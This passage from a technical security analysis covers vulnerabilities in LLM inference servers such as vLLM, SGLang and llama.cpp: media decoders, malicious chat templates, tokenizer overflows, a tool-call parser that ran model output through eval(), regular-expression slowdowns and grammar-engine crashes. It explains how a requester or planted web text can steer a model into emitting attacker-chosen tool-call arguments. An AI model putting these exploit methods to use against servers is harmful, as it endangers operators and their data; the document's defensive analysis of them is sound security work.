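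Running the fetcher in a separate process does little against this kind of attack, because its requests still come from the same machine. Restricting the network addresses it can reach does help. Sysdig recommends letting inference machines connect only to their model storage and logging services, and using the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which requires a session token that a simple image loader cannot request.

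An operator who wants users to send links can't follow the first recommendation on the machine that runs the model, because that machine has to reach the sites hosting the pictures. Moving the fetcher to a separate machine or container solves this. The fetcher can then be limited to the internet, and the model's machine to internal systems. This also helps protect the weights, because GPU machines often have credentials for the storage that holds the model files, and someone who tricks a fetcher running on one might be able to copy the weights without exploiting a decoder.

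### Decoder bugs found by AI

Since 2025, AI systems have been finding FFmpeg bugs that years of fuzzing and review had missed. Google's Big Sleep, among the first of these systems, found twenty flaws in open-source software, including FFmpeg and the image library ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. depthfirst reports that Big Sleep found 13 flaws in FFmpeg alone.

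Google's AI reported a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for a LucasArts codec, which affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a video game from 1995. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that the maintainers were annoyed that a very rich company was sending bug reports to volunteers without sending fixes. They have a point about the work falling to volunteers. But people who run servers that decode strangers' files can't dismiss a bug because the format is obscure, since an attacker can send a file that uses any decoder in the installed build.

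In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a codec that nearly everyone uses. Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, found the bug. The decoder numbers the slices of each frame and records in a table which slice owns each block of pixels. The table reserves one number to mean "no slice", but the slice counter had no upper limit and could reach that number. The decoder would then treat a nonexistent block as a real neighbour and write outside its buffer. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the bug critical, because it allows only a few bytes to be written out of bounds and would be hard to exploit. In several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, the model also found other flaws in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 code.

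depthfirst then reported 21 more flaws, found for about $1,000. The oldest dates from 2003. The company sells this kind of analysis and the cost is its own figure, but it produced a working test file for each bug. Not all of them threaten a model server. Seven are in code for streaming protocols such as RTP and RTSP, and two in the handling of command-line options, which a server that downloads a file and passes it to FFmpeg probably never reaches. The flaws in the AVI reader and the VP9 decoder are more relevant.

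Audio decoders have the same problems. Mythos Preview found that FFmpeg could write outside its buffer when decoding the On2 format (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*) and the FastAudio format (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*). It also found that FFmpeg could read outside the buffer when decoding a variant of ADPCM (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*). A server that accepts speech but no video can therefore run the same risky library. A client can reach these decoders only if the installed copy of FFmpeg includes them.

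Finding bugs now takes little effort, but fixing them everywhere is still slow. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* gives the dates for a flaw in the decoder for GoToMeeting recordings. The finding entered Anthropic's tracker on 24 March 2026, reached the maintainers on 10 May after 47 days of checking, and had a patch nine days later. The patch then has to reach every package with its own copy of FFmpeg, and the JPEG2000 flaw was still reachable through vLLM months after its disclosure. Attackers can search the same code with similar tools. An operator should probably assume that any decoder in use has an exploitable bug that someone knows about, so where the decoder runs matters more.

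### Decoding on the GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs contain a hardware video decoder, NVDEC. PyNvVideoCodec, one of vLLM's four video libraries, uses it, and TorchCodec can also decode on the GPU. vLLM then keeps the decoded frames in GPU memory, which is efficient because the model needs them there, but also puts the decoder's output on the same GPU as the weights.

The decoder can run in a separate process from the weights. In a GitHub discussion of GPU decoding for vLLM, the developers put decoding in the frontend, which is still separate from the engine core. But with several copies of the model, there is no way to tell in advance from the frontend which GPU will handle a request. Their solution was to run many independent vLLM instances, each in a container with one GPU. The frontend and the model then share that GPU, and the memory budget has to cover both.

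The driver normally prevents two processes on one GPU from reading each other's GPU memory. But GPU decoding gives the process that reads strangers' videos access to the GPU, which a strict sandbox would deny, and a compromised decoder could use that access to attack the driver. In the one-GPU layout, vLLM also runs the grammar engine in the same process as the weights by default. An operator who adopts GPU decoding to speed up video may therefore end up with less separation between the grammar engine and the weights.

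Hardware decoding has a security advantage, since it replaces much C code and handles only a few codecs. According to NVIDIA's *Video Decode GPU Requirements*, Dynamo uses NVDEC to decode H.264 and H.265. If the operator has turned on decoding in the frontend, it also uses a cut-down FFmpeg to decode VP8 and VP9 on the CPU. The vLLM images include OpenCV for still pictures only, according to another edition of the page. By default, such an image should have no decoder for JPEG2000 or MagicYUV video. Operators can add more decoders through a separate installation step, described in NVIDIA's *Additional Media Decoders*, so that the choice is visible in the deployment's files.

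Software still has to open the container before NVDEC gets any data, so bugs like the one in the DHAV reader remain possible. Dynamo's cut-down FFmpeg leaves out H.264 and H.265, so an operator who wants to decode these common formats on a machine without a GPU has to install a broader software decoder and accept its risks. NVIDIA's nvJPEG library decodes JPEG files on the GPU, which raises a similar question for still images. The decoders could run on a separate GPU, but the server would then have to copy the frames to the model's GPU, which takes time.

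## Tokenizers, chat templates and tool-call parsers

The code that handles text on a model server is much smaller than a media library, and much of it is written in Python or Rust, which rule out most memory-safety bugs. Even so, two flaws in vLLM's text handling have severity scores of 8.8, compared with 9.8 for the video attack, and one of them was considerably easier to exploit.

vLLM's web server runs the chat template, tokenizer and tool-call parser in the API server process, separate from the process that holds the weights, while llama.cpp runs all three in the same process as the weights.

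### Chat templates

A chat model learns to read conversations in one exact layout, which the chat template has to reproduce. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, describes a chat template as a tokenizer attribute written in Jinja, a template language with Python-like syntax. A simple template loops over the messages, prints each one's role and content, and adds an end marker. It can then add the opening of the assistant's turn so that the model starts an answer.

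Templates are programs and have ordinary bugs. A message's content can be a string or a list of parts, and the Kimi K2 model's template did not handle both correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging the model's tool calls, describes how the resulting malformed prompt confused the model. The Kimi team then changed the template to check the content's type.

A template can also be malicious, and it usually arrives in the same download as the model. In Jinja's ordinary mode, template code can look up the attributes of the Python objects it works with. It can follow these from an object to its class, then to other classes, and eventually to a function that runs commands. Jinja's restricted mode, which its documentation calls a sandbox, blocks these lookups using only checks inside the same process, which the operating system does not enforce.

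SGLang used the ordinary mode in its reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the problem as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. An attacker publishes a model file whose template contains Python code and a phrase that makes SGLang take the vulnerable path. After an operator downloads and loads the file, the code runs when a request reaches `/v1/rerank`. CERT/CC recommended the restricted mode, but had received no reply or patch from SGLang's maintainers when it last updated its note on 27 April.

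An attacker who publishes a model already has its weights, but may still gain access to weights derived from it, because companies often train published models further on their own data. A company keeps the new weights secret but may well still use the publisher's original template file. The publisher's code then runs on a server holding weights the publisher has never seen.

### When the request brings its own template

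vLLM's web server also let clients send a template with the request, in a field called `chat_template`. The danger here was denial of service, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* describes it under the number CVE-2025-61620. Jinja has loops, and loops can contain other loops. Three of them, each with 10,000 rounds and one inside another, fit in a couple of hundred characters and need a trillion steps. At ten million steps a second, that would keep a processor core busy for more than a day. Jinja's restricted mode is not much help, because a template is supposed to be able to loop.

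Refusing the `chat_template` field was not enough to prevent the attack, because clients could also send `chat_template_kwargs`, a set of extra options for the template. vLLM put its own options, including the template to use, into a Python dictionary and then copied the client's options over them. A client could therefore replace the template by naming one of the extra options `chat_template`.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) dates the advisory to 7 October 2025. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 up to but not including 0.11.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates it as moderate because an attacker needs authenticated access or the ability to supply templates. The rating seems fair for an attack that can only exhaust the server's resources, though most customers of a public service would meet that condition.

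Version 0.11.0 still let clients overwrite other options in the same way. One of these, `tokenize`, makes the template step also run the tokenizer, which vLLM's developers never intended at that point. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) explains that this could block the API server, which handles its connections in an event loop, a single thread that switches to another connection only when the current one has to wait. Tokenizing a long text involves no waiting, so the server could not handle other connections until the tokenizer had finished. vLLM's developers fixed this in 0.11.1, and OSV's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5.

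While the API server is stuck, the model can continue processing requests it has already received, but the answers can't reach users because they have to go out through the API server. Running the server and the model in separate processes therefore does little against denial of service if every request has to pass through the same API server. Running several API servers would help more, but an attacker could still block them all by sending one such request to each.

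### Byte-pair encoding

The template outputs one long text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens. Most current language models use some form of byte-pair encoding, a method that learns from sample text which characters to join.

Suppose the sample consists of four words, *pack pack back race*. The training program splits each word into letters and counts neighbouring pairs. The pair *a* and *c* occurs four times, more than any other, so the program adds the token *ac* to the vocabulary. The most common pair is then *ac* and *k*, which occurs three times and becomes *ack*. Next, *p* and *ack*, which occurs twice, becomes *pack*. A real tokenizer typically starts from bytes instead of letters, so that it can represent any text, and it learns tens or hundreds of thousands of these merge rules.

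To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer applies the rules in the order the training program found them. The word *packs* goes from *p a c k s* to *p ac k s*, then *p ack s* and finally *pack s*, which is two tokens. The word *racks* stops at *r ack s* because no rule joins *r* to *ack*.

Developers mostly write tokenizers in compiled languages so that they can process long prompts quickly. Hugging Face's tokenizers library is written in Rust, while Google's SentencePiece and llama.cpp's own tokenizer are written in C++. Python code often surrounds these tokenizers, such as the vLLM code that reserves positions for images among the text tokens.

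The model's publisher supplies both the vocabulary and the merge rules, so a malicious publisher, not only a malicious requester, can attack a tokenizer.

### Memory corruption

CVE-2025-52566 is a memory-safety bug in llama.cpp that a requester's text could trigger. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) attributes it to a mix-up between signed and unsigned integers in the check that compares the token count with the available space.

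For example, an unsigned eight-bit number runs from 0 to 255, while a signed one runs from −128 to 127. If a program stores 200 as an unsigned number and then reads it as a signed one, it gets −56. Suppose a text produces 200 tokens and there is room for 100. The program checks whether −56 is more than 100, finds that it isn't, and copies all 200 tokens into the space for 100.

With the more common 32-bit numbers, the sign flips above 2,147,483,647. If llama.cpp's counter was 32-bit, the attacker needed at least two gigabytes of text, and a limit on request size would have stopped the attack. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) rates the severity at 8.6 but classifies the attack as local and requiring a user's help, which describes someone running a model on a laptop better than it describes a public server. The developers fixed the bug in version b5721. The bug is important mainly because llama.cpp's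 server runs the tokenizer in the same process as the weights, so an overflow has no process boundary to cross.

Among the recorded flaws described here, the publisher's files have caused more memory corruption than the requester's text. Before version b5662, a model's vocabulary could corrupt llama.cpp's memory and possibly allow code execution, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-49847*. SentencePiece before version 0.2.1 had a heap overflow that a crafted model file could trigger, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1909* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5. Red Hat's AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI are affected if they process untrusted model files, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1260*, which covers the same library.

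A similar mistake in Hugging Face's library does less harm because the library is written in Rust. OSV's *CVE-2026-85670* (2026) describes how the library reserves a buffer as long as the longest entry in the vocabulary and then writes the result of each merge rule into it. If the longest entry is *pack*, the buffer has four bytes. A malicious file can list a rule that joins *pack* and *age*, and the seven bytes of *package* don't fit. In C++, the last three would probably overwrite whatever came next in memory. Rust checks the length and stops the program, so the attacker can cause a crash while the model is loading but can't overwrite memory.

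The protection may be incomplete, though, because the same OSV entry mentions a second defect in the same place, a subtraction that can go below zero. A debug build stops there as well, but in a release build, which is what people normally run, the subtraction could corrupt memory.

An operator has some time to deal with files like these, because the code reads them when it loads the model, not when a stranger sends a request. Loading a new model first on a machine with no secrets on it would reveal the crash in Hugging Face's library, but would not reliably reveal a file that corrupts memory without crashing the program.

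### Slow code and false markers

CVE-2025-46560 is a flaw in vLLM that wasted time but did not corrupt memory. A model that accepts pictures receives each one as a run of tokens. The text contains a placeholder for each picture, which vLLM replaces with the right number of tokens. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the slowdown to an inefficient way of joining lists, which made the running time grow with the square of the input length.

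If every placeholder expands to 1,000 tokens and the program copies the whole list each time it adds another run, it copies about 5 million tokens in total for 100 placeholders and about 500 million for 1,000. A request ten times as long therefore takes a hundred times as much work. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.0 up to but not including 0.8.5 and has a severity score of 6.5. Running the code in a separate process would not have made it faster, but a time limit on that process could have confined the delay to the request that caused it.

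A chat template joins its own markers and the user's words into one text, which no longer shows who wrote which part. A user who types out a marker may therefore produce the same token as the template would. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) records that vLLM treated such text as control information from version 0.6.1 until 0.20.0. A prompt with no image could contain a typed image placeholder, and vLLM could crash because the image data it expected was missing. The usual remedy is to tokenize the user's words separately with special tokens switched off, so that a typed marker is encoded as ordinary text.

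### Prompt embeddings

A client that sends embeddings instead of text skips the tokenizer. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model normally looks up for each token as its first step. An example in NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo sends ten embeddings of 4,096 numbers each (NVIDIA). At four bytes per number, that is about 164 kilobytes, compared with about 40 bytes for ten tokens of English text.

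The client serializes this block of numbers, or tensor, with PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for its mathematics. vLLM then rebuilds it with the function `torch.load`. PyTorch's file format builds on pickle, a Python format in which data can include instructions to call functions, so loading a stranger's file can amount to running a stranger's program. vLLM had taken the standard precaution and set the option `weights_only=True`, which permits only a short list of harmless operations. (Despite the name, the option does nothing to protect the model's weights.)

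The flaw, CVE-2025-62164, was in a different part of the loading process. A tensor that consists mostly of zeros can be stored in sparse form, as a list of its nonzero values and their positions. To turn it back into an ordinary tensor, the program reserves memory for the shape declared in the file and writes each value at its position. A malicious file can declare ten rows and then give a value for row 5,000. With 4,096 columns of four-byte numbers, the program would write the value about 82 megabytes past the start of a 164-kilobyte buffer. In principle, the attacker chooses both the location and the value, which gives more control than the overflow in the video attack.

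PyTorch can check the positions, but since version 2.8.0 it has done so only if the program enables the check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, vLLM did not enable it. The flaw affected vLLM from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1, has a severity score of 8.8, and could crash the server or possibly run the attacker's code. The danger appeared when a default changed in PyTorch, so vLLM's loading code may have looked the same before and after, and a review of vLLM's own source could easily have missed the flaw.

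Prompt embeddings are now off unless operators enable them with `--enable-prompt-embeds`. The vLLM project advises enabling them only for trusted users, because a tensor of the wrong shape may crash the engine. This advice is sensible, and few services need the feature. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, which covers the company's packaged model servers, lists it as available with vLLM but not with TensorRT-LLM or SGLang.

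vLLM still decodes clients' tensors with `torch.load`, now in a pool of threads so that the event loop can continue meanwhile (vLLM). This deals with the delay but not with memory corruption, since threads share the process's memory. A simpler format would remove more of the risk. If the client sent only a shape and the plain numbers, the server would have to check little more than that the shape was acceptable and that the number of bytes matched it.

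### Why the model's output is untrusted

A tool-call parser needs the same care as a parser that reads the request directly, because a requester can dictate the model's output, even though it can look like the server's own data. Someone who hides instructions in a video or web page that the model reads can do the same. Searching requests for dangerous strings doesn't prevent this, because a requester can supply a string backwards or in pieces and ask the model to reconstruct it. An attempt may fail, but the attacker can usually try again.

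Some engines can check tool calls strictly, which restricts the form of the output. This can force the model to write a correct function name and the right number of arguments, but a free-text argument can still contain almost anything.

Model families use different tool-call formats, so an engine needs many parsers. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. vLLM server usage* lists the `--tool-call-parser` option, which lets the operator choose a parser, and another option that loads one from a plugin. A plugin written in a hurry for a new model would run in the same process as the rest of the API server.

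Developers also have a reason to make these parsers lenient. In the Kimi K2 case, vLLM sometimes failed to parse correct tool calls because it was too strict about their identifiers. Users immediately notice rejected calls and complain, but probably nobody notices that a parser accepts too much until someone attacks it.

### Running the model's words as Python

Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes tool calls with XML-style tags. The format is described in the documentation of EasyDeL, another project with a parser for this model. One tag names the function, and each argument sits between its own tags. In a call to the travel app's `get_weather`, `Lisbon` would appear between the location tags.

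The tags do not show a value's type. The characters `12` might be a number or a string, whereas JSON would put the string in quotation marks. The parser therefore looks up the type in the tool definition sent with the request and converts the characters to match.

vLLM's parser also had to do something with types it did not recognize, and it passed those values to `eval()`, a Python function that runs a piece of text as a Python expression. Given `[3, 4]`, `eval()` returns a list of two numbers, which is presumably what the developer wanted. Given an expression that imports Python's operating-system module and starts a command, it starts the command. This flaw is CVE-2025-9141, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions for reaching it:

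1. The operator has turned on tool calling with `--enable-auto-tool-choice`.
2. The operator has selected this parser with `--tool-call-parser qwen3_coder`.
3. The type of the parameter is missing or is one that the parser does not recognize.

Anyone who followed the instructions for serving Qwen3-Coder with automatic tool calls would have met the first two conditions. An attacker could meet the third, because the requester writes the tool definitions. The attacker could define a tool with one parameter, give the parameter an invented type, and ask the model to call the tool with a particular expression as the argument. The model would probably comply, since programming models routinely write such expressions. The tool did not have to exist, because vLLM ran the expression while parsing the arguments, before the client received the call.

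An attacker who could only plant text on a web page had a harder task. The app that read the page would need to already have a tool with an untyped parameter, and the model would have to call that tool.

The flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8, affected vLLM versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and vLLM fixed it in 0.10.1.1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to 21 August 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important rather than critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials, and adds that the flaw never affected Red Hat's products. The need for credentials offers less protection than it suggests, because vLLM requires a key only if the operator has set one, and a commercial service gives keys to anyone who signs up.

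This attack needed very little skill compared with the video attack. To exploit the JPEG2000 overflow, an attacker had to leak a memory address, work out where to place the extra bytes and perhaps retry after several server crashes. An attacker exploiting `eval()` didn't need to know the memory layout, and nothing about the method would crash the server. Both attacks ran the attacker's code in the API server process.

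Python's `ast.literal_eval` is safer for this job because it accepts numbers, strings, lists and other plain values but does not call functions. A very large or deeply nested value can still exhaust memory or crash the interpreter, so the parser would also need a limit on input length.

### A regular expression that ran for five minutes

Some models write a tool call as if it were Python, for example `[get_weather(location="Lisbon")]`. vLLM's parser for this format matched the text against a regular expression rather than running it as code, but the matching caused a different flaw, CVE-2025-48887.

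The expression contained repetitions inside other repetitions, so there were many ways to divide the same text among them. When one division fails, a typical regular-expression engine goes back and tries another. If the text almost matches, the engine has to try them all. OSV's *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025) reports that the comparison for such a text took 0.025 seconds with 54 characters, 0.5 seconds with 70, 13 seconds with 86 and 319 seconds with 102. Each additional 16 characters multiplied the time by more than 20, so 118 characters would take roughly two hours.

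The attacker has to get the model to write these hundred or so characters, which is a short output for a language model. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.9.0 and has a severity score of 6.5. The developers' fix reduced the growth from exponential to quadratic, but according to OSV the expression may still cause problems.

According to OSV, the server may also keep holding the request's KV cache while the parser is stuck. This cache is usually in GPU memory, so a few stuck requests could leave less room for other requests, even though the parser runs on the CPU in another process. Moving the work to a thread may not help much, because Python's standard regular-expression engine holds the interpreter lock while it searches. Running the search in a separate process would at least let the server kill it after a second and report an error for that one request.

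### What Rust would and would not fix

The parser for Qwen3-Coder was written in Python, a memory-safe language, and wrote nothing outside its buffers, but it was programmed to execute its input as code. Memory safety does not prevent this, so an operator has to check both that a parser is memory-safe and that it does not run its input.

Moving the text parsers to Rust, as Dynamo and vLLM's experimental frontend do, would have benefits beyond memory safety. Rust compiles programs in advance and has no built-in equivalent of `eval()`, so a developer could not make the same mistake with a single function call. Its most common regular-expression library also guarantees that search time grows at most linearly with the length of the text, which rules out slowdowns like the one above.

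Chat templates are harder to make safe in this way. A template is a program, so a server needs an interpreter to run it, whatever language the server is written in. A Rust interpreter can leave out access to operating system commands, but it still has to allow loops, so it needs limits on time and memory.

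## Grammar engines for structured output

Like a tokenizer, a grammar engine reads text from the requester, but it also helps select every token the model generates. This makes it harder to move into a separate process than any other parser. In SGLang, and in vLLM on one GPU, it runs in the process that holds the weights.

### From a schema to a bitmask

The engine first compiles the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state represents a position in a valid answer, and each character moves the automaton to its next state. Before each token is chosen, the engine computes a bitmask of the tokens the automaton could accept from its current state. The GPU then sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. Converting scores to probabilities involves raising *e* to the power of each score, so these tokens get a probability of exactly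 zero. The engine then moves the automaton forward over the characters of the chosen token.

Suppose a schema allows only the answers `sun` and `snow`, and the vocabulary has eight tokens: `s`, `u`, `n`, `o`, `w`, `su`, `now` and an end marker. (The example leaves out the quotation marks that JSON would add.) If the model picks `s` and then `now`, the engine produces these masks, with one bit per token in the order above:

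| Text so far | Allowed tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `s`, `su` | 10000100 |
| `s` | `u`, `n`, `now` | 01100010 |
| `snow` | end marker | 00000001 |

At the start, the model might give `now` a probability of 50%, `s` 20%, `su` 10% and the end marker 20%. The mask removes `now` and the end marker, and rescaling raises `s` to two thirds and `su` to one third. After `s`, `now` is allowed because it completes `snow`, and it moves the automaton three characters at once.

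Masks are slow to compute because a token can contain several characters. The engine has to determine whether the automaton could consume all the characters of each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Engines therefore tend to do part of this work during compilation, which makes compilation slower but masks faster to compute.

A fixed number of states is enough for a regular expression, but not for JSON in general, because JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth. For JSON, the automaton also needs a stack, a list that grows by one entry at each opening brace and shrinks by one at each closing brace. Gordic notes that grammars of this kind cover most programming languages. Programmers often handle nesting with functions that call themselves, which are the source of several flaws below.

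### Where the steps run in vLLM

vLLM can use four grammar engines: XGrammar, Guidance, Outlines and LM Format Enforcer. Since V1, each server uses only one of them for all its requests.

vLLM's engine core both compiles schemas and fills in masks. It compiles with half as many threads as the machine has processor cores, and the scheduler skips a request until its grammar is ready, checking again at each step. If more than 128 requests in a step need a mask, up to eight threads can fill them in batches of sixteen. By default, the mask allows every token while a reasoning model is thinking, so the schema restricts only the answer (vLLM).

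Finally, the GPU worker copies the masks to the GPU alongside other work, and a small GPU program unpacks the bits and overwrites the disallowed scores (vLLM). The worker then picks a token and returns the token's number to the engine core, which advances the automaton.

When several processes run whole engines in step under `torchrun`, vLLM does not compile grammars in the background, so a schema that is slow to compile holds up the entire engine. Each process has its own scheduler, and if one finished compiling before another, their lists of ready requests would differ and the processes could wait for each other forever.

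### Schemas that stop the server

A client could crash vLLM versions from 0.8.0 up to but not including 0.9.0 by sending a schema with a misspelled type. OSV's *GHSA-6qc9-v4r8-22xg*, which describes CVE-2025-48942, gives an example in which a field has the type `stsring`. XGrammar rejected the schema by raising an exception, as libraries normally do. The exception stayed in the background thread until the scheduler checked whether compilation had finished. It was then raised in the engine core's main loop, where no code caught it, and the engine core stopped. The log ends with the process on the other side of the connection shutting down as well.

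An invalid regular expression had the same effect, according to OSV's *GHSA-9hcf-v7m4-6m2j* (2025). These crashes disrupt the operator's service more than a crash in a media decoder would, because the engine core directs the GPU workers, so everything has to restart and the weights have to be reloaded.

vLLM's developers fixed both flaws with one change. A comment in the vLLM source says that the engine core still needs to handle failed XGrammar compilations, though it calls them unlikely because the API server's side tests the schema first. That test may have a useful side effect. If it runs the same library code, a schema that crashes the library will probably take down the API server first and leave the model loaded.

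XGrammar caches compiled grammars in memory, and before version 0.1.18 it did not limit how many it kept. OSV's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (April 2025) describes how a client could fill a server's memory by sending many very short requests, each with a different schema. If each compiled grammar took one megabyte (an assumed figure), 500,000 requests would fill 500 gigabytes, in less than an hour and a half at 100 requests a second. The problem affected vLLM from 0.6.5 up to but not including 0.8.4. Configuring a different grammar engine did not help on vLLM's older V0 design, because a client could ask for XGrammar in the request. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the XGrammar flaw as CVE-2025-32381.

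CVE-2025-58446 involves one large schema. The example in OSV's *GHSA-9q5r-wfvf-rr7f* (2025) has eight colour fields, each of which must contain one of 10,000 random ten-letter words. The resulting grammar is about 70,000 tokens long, which fits in the context window of most models, but XGrammar took minutes to process it, much longer than the model itself needed, according to the person who reported the flaw. Only version 0.1.23 was affected, because it introduced a slow optimization step. Version 0.1.24 sped the step up and turned parts of it off for large grammars.

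vLLM has 16 compiling threads on a machine with 32 processor cores, so 16 requests with schemas that are slow to compile would occupy all of them, and every later request with a new schema would have to wait. Requests without a schema could continue, provided the compiler did not hold Python's interpreter lock.

CVE-2026-25048 is a crash that Python code cannot catch. GCVE's *GHSA-7RGV-GQHR-FXG3* (2026) includes a program that writes a grammar rule with 30,000 opening parentheses followed by the letter *a*. A parser that calls itself at each parenthesis has 30,000 unfinished calls by the time it reaches the *a*, each using part of the thread's call stack. An eight-megabyte stack, a common limit on Linux, has room for about 280 bytes per call. When the stack runs out, the operating system kills the whole process. The misspelled type in the Sligo request, by contrast, caused an ordinary error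 that better code could have handled.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 8.7 and lists XGrammar 0.1.32 as the fixed version. Safety's *CVE-2026-25048* names the vulnerable function, which compiles grammars, so the crash happens before the model generates anything.

A related flaw, CVE-2025-57809, needs no deep nesting. Some grammar rules refer to themselves before consuming any text. In the rule `list ::= list "a"`, for example, the engine must expand `list` before it can expand `list`. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57809* reports that recursive definitions could send XGrammar into endless recursion until it crashed. The affected function's name suggests that it belongs to the code that follows the model's output as well as to the compiler, which could limit the protection gained by running the compiler in a separate process.

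Regular expressions can also be slow to compile, a separate problem from the slow search in vLLM's tool-call parser. For example, the 16-character pattern `(a|b)*a(a|b){20}` accepts any string of *a*s and *b*s whose 21st character from the end is an *a*. The automaton reads from left to right without any indication of where the string will end, so its state has to record the last 21 characters. There are 2²¹, or about two million, combinations, and a fully built automaton needs a state for each.

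OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) describes this kind of growth in vLLM before version 0.24.0. With XGrammar or Outlines, vLLM compiled a client's regular expression without a time limit, so one request could hang a worker indefinitely. vLLM's Outlines code rejected some kinds of pattern but did not estimate how large the automaton would become. The fix did not cover LM Format Enforcer, another of the four engines. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) records the same mistake there, which vLLM's developers corrected in version 0.26.0.

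No known flaw in XGrammar or in vLLM's grammar code has gone beyond denial of service. Their severity scores include harm to availability but not to confidentiality or integrity, which means that nobody has shown a way to use these flaws to read the server's data or run code. SGLang and TensorRT-LLM can also use XGrammar, but they add their own code, so this conclusion is less certain for them. XGrammar is a C++ library that parses complicated, untrusted input, so a memory-safety bug in it would not be surprising.

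### Memory bugs in llama.cpp's grammar code

llama.cpp has its own grammar engine, also in C++, and the record there is slightly worse. In May 2024, llamafile, a project that packs llama.cpp and a model into a single executable file, announced a fix for what it called a memory bug in the shared grammar parser. The grammar `root::="`, which opens a quotation and never closes it, crashed the program. Richard Johnson of the security company Eclypsium found the bug, and the project urged anyone running a public server to upgrade.

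The patch, llama.cpp's *Fix memory bug in grammar parser (#7194)*, adds three checks for the end of the input, one each inside quotation marks, square brackets and character ranges. Without them, the parser could apparently read past the end of the grammar into adjacent memory. The patch also makes two programs exit cleanly when they fail to set up the component that picks tokens, so the crash may have come partly from continuing after a failed parse. Neither project reports more than a crash.

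A later flaw, CVE-2026-2069, caused the same kind of crash as the 30,000 parentheses. In *llama.cpp commit 55abc39 Stack-based Buffer Overflow*, the reporter, TYGLS (2026), describes nested repetitions such as `(...*)*` that made a function call itself until the stack was full. OSV's *CVE-2026-2069* (2026) calls the flaw a stack-based buffer overflow, which is misleading because that term normally means writing past the end of a buffer on the call stack. The title of Red Hat's *Bug 2437911 (CVE-2026-2069)* (2026) more accurately calls it infinite recursion.

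OSV rates its severity at only 3.3, on the assumption that the attack is local. The score seems too low for a server that accepts grammars from clients, since an attacker could send the pattern over the network.

llama.cpp first translates a JSON schema into its own grammar notation and then parses the result, so a schema passes through two parsers. The translator has had at least three flaws in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17500* (2026) describes a null pointer dereference, in which the program tries to use memory at address zero and normally crashes. Debian's *CVE-2026-17501* and Debian's *CVE-2026-52130* both describe uncontrolled recursion. For the two flaws published in July, numbers 17500 and 17501, the proposed fixes were still waiting for acceptance when the entries were written.

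None of these entries reports code execution, but llama.cpp's server keeps this code and the weights in one process, so a crash always unloads the model.

### How large the mask is

Compiling a schema in a separate process would have little effect on speed, because it happens only once per request. But the engine must compute a mask for every token, and it can't compute the next mask until the model has generated the preceding token.

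Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. vLLM packs the bits into 32-bit integers, so each mask takes

128,256 ÷ 32 = 4,008 integers, and 4,008 × 4 = 16,032 bytes.

If the model processes 256 sequences at once and each has a schema, the masks take up 256 × 16,032 = 4,104,192 bytes, or about 4.1 megabytes, per step. In the other direction, the grammar engine needs only the 256 token numbers, which take up about one kilobyte.

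Assuming one process can copy data to another on the same machine at 10 gigabytes a second, copying the 4.1 megabytes for 256 sequences takes about 0.4 milliseconds. That is 8% of the 5-millisecond step in vLLM's H100 example, though a step with 256 sequences will take longer. If the step takes 20 milliseconds, the copy is 2% of it. Copying the data for a single sequence takes less than two microseconds.

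The amount of data is therefore not a serious obstacle, and vLLM on several GPUs already sends the masks from the engine core to the GPU workers at every step. Timing is a harder problem. The GPU needs the mask only after it has computed the scores, so a grammar engine running in parallel with it has most of a step to finish. In the August 2025 code that Gordic describes, however, the engine core filled in the masks during scheduling, before the model started. In that order, a delay in another process would add directly to the inter-token latency of every request in the batch.

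In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. This multiplies the work, because vLLM needs a mask for each drafted position plus one more. Three drafted tokens therefore raise the 4.1 megabytes to 16.4. The engine core also has to advance the automaton through the draft and roll it back, because the large model may reject some of the tokens. A grammar engine in another process would have to receive the draft before it could start.

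### Three ways to contain a grammar engine

One option is to compile the schema in a sandboxed process and send the finished automaton to the engine core, which then does not parse the client's schema. This adds one exchange per request. If the compiler crashes or takes too long, only that request fails.

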